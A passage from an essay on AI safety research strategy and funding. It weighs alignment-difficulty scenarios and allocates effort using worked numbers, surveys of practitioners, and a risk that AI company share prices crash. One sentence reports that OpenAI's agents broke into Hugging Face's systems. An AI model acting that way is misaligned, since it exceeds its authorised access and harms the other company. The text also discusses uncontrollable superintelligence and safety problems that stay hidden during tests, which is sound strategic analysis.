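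The model's main fault is that it treats the fields as separate, although progress in technical work and progress in policy each make the other more valuable. It also assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't represent a problem that needs a team of fifty before work on it yields anything. The calculation is most useful for small changes to an existing field and helps little in deciding whether to start one.

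Funders seldom calculate like this. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. But if they wrote down their weights, they would see whether they disagree about values, tractability or headcounts.

### Planning for easy and hard cases

It is hard to decide how much effort each kind of work should get because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. One response is to spread the field's effort over work suited to different levels of difficulty, as an investor spreads money over companies.

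In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the easy one, existing techniques are largely sufficient to align advanced AI, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the very hard one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build it. The useful work in that case is to show that safety methods fail and to warn governments.

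Different work pays off in each scenario, roughly as follows:

| Work | Easy | Intermediate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse and present failures | Very useful | Useful | Little effect on the outcome |
| Experiments on oversight and interpretability | Mostly unnecessary | Very useful | Useful as evidence that methods fail |
| Theory for superintelligence | Mostly unnecessary | Useful where experiments miss something | Useful if it finds a solution or shows why there is none |
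| Agreements to halt AI | Costly | Useful for buying time | Essential |

MIRI's change of priorities makes most sense in the last column, while Google DeepMind's plan to test its methods on each generation of models assumes something like the middle column.

Of the options in the table, theoretical work on superintelligence has the most uncertain value. It matters most if the problem is too hard for ordinary experiments but still solvable in the time available, and nobody knows how likely that is. This is a reason to fund some theory, but not to devote the whole field to it.

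To turn the scenarios into a division of effort, multiply the value of each kind of work by the probability of each scenario. Suppose that experiments have a value of 0 in the easy case, 10 in the intermediate case and 2 in the very hard case. Work towards a halt has values of 0, 3 and 10, and near-term safety has values of 5, 2 and 0. (These numbers are invented too, and leave theory out for simplicity.) If the three scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, experiments get a weight of 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4. With logarithmic returns, the best shares are in proportion to the weights:

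| Probability of easy, intermediate, very hard | Experiments | Work towards a halt | Near-term safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 34% | 57% | 9% |

Even someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard would keep a third of the effort in experiments, because the first few hundred people in any field achieve more than the next few hundred.

One person can't usefully divide a career between several kinds of work, and doesn't need to. A funder or researcher can put everything into one kind if the rest of the field is doing too little of it. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes one such approach. The grantmaker thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at anything like the present level of alignment theory, and funds only work that might delay or avert such a system.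 This includes technical research ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent AI. The plan would be risky for the whole field, but it is reasonable for a single small funder because the larger funders mostly support other things.

The probabilities should change as evidence comes in, but good behaviour by current models is hard to interpret. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system. Suppose current models pass their safety tests, and this result had a 90% chance in the easy scenario, 40% in the intermediate one, where problems show up early, and 90% in the very hard one, where they stay hidden. If the scenarios started at 30%, 50% and 20%, their probabilities become about 42%, 31% and 28%. The good result makes both the easy and the very hard scenarios more likely.

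Supporters and critics of the sharp left turn hypothesis disagree about whether very hard problems would stay hidden. If those problems would also show up early, good results are a straightforward reason for optimism.

### What practitioners would change

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what the field should do and what it had got wrong. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published the results as *Big Picture AI Safety*. The experts were most excited about interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its outputs. They disagreed about the field's mistakes, but common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument and ignoring policy for too long.

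Seven of them expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time. Two of the seven thought people should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because researchers could study language models but not a design nobody had invented. MIRI reasoned the opposite way in 2014, when there was no promising system to study and theory was the obvious place to start.

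The sample was small and mostly excluded the specialists' side of the argument. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The field has since moved in the direction the interviewees favoured. Policy work has grown rapidly, and many research topics now use present models.

Practitioners still seem to want more advocacy and policy work. In a survey in February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential risk, 58 attendees each chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. On average, respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. One critic pointed out that the guests came largely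 from one circle of like-minded people, and that some may have assumed a fixed budget while others did not. The organisers also didn't ask separately about superintelligence alignment, so a respondent could have thought it was underfunded even if they considered technical research as a whole well funded.

The newest worry is about where AI safety funding comes from. In October 2026 Austin Chen wrote a list of questions for a strategy summit, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, and published it in November with comments from about five people. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

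Much of the field's money depends on those share prices. Chen lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as examples, and suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have a lot invested in AI. Moskovitz's foundation provides most of Coefficient's money. Stan points out that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If AI shares fell sharply, outside checks on AI companies could lose funding at the same time as the companies.

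Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI slowed down. That is plausible for urgent work, such as preparing for systems due next year, but probably wrong for slow theoretical work that has to be done in sequence. A crash would give researchers more years to finish that work while cutting their funding.

A funder who wants that work to survive could set aside money for it in assets other than AI shares. Five years of funding for a theory group that costs $3 million a year would come to $15 million, or 1.5% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.
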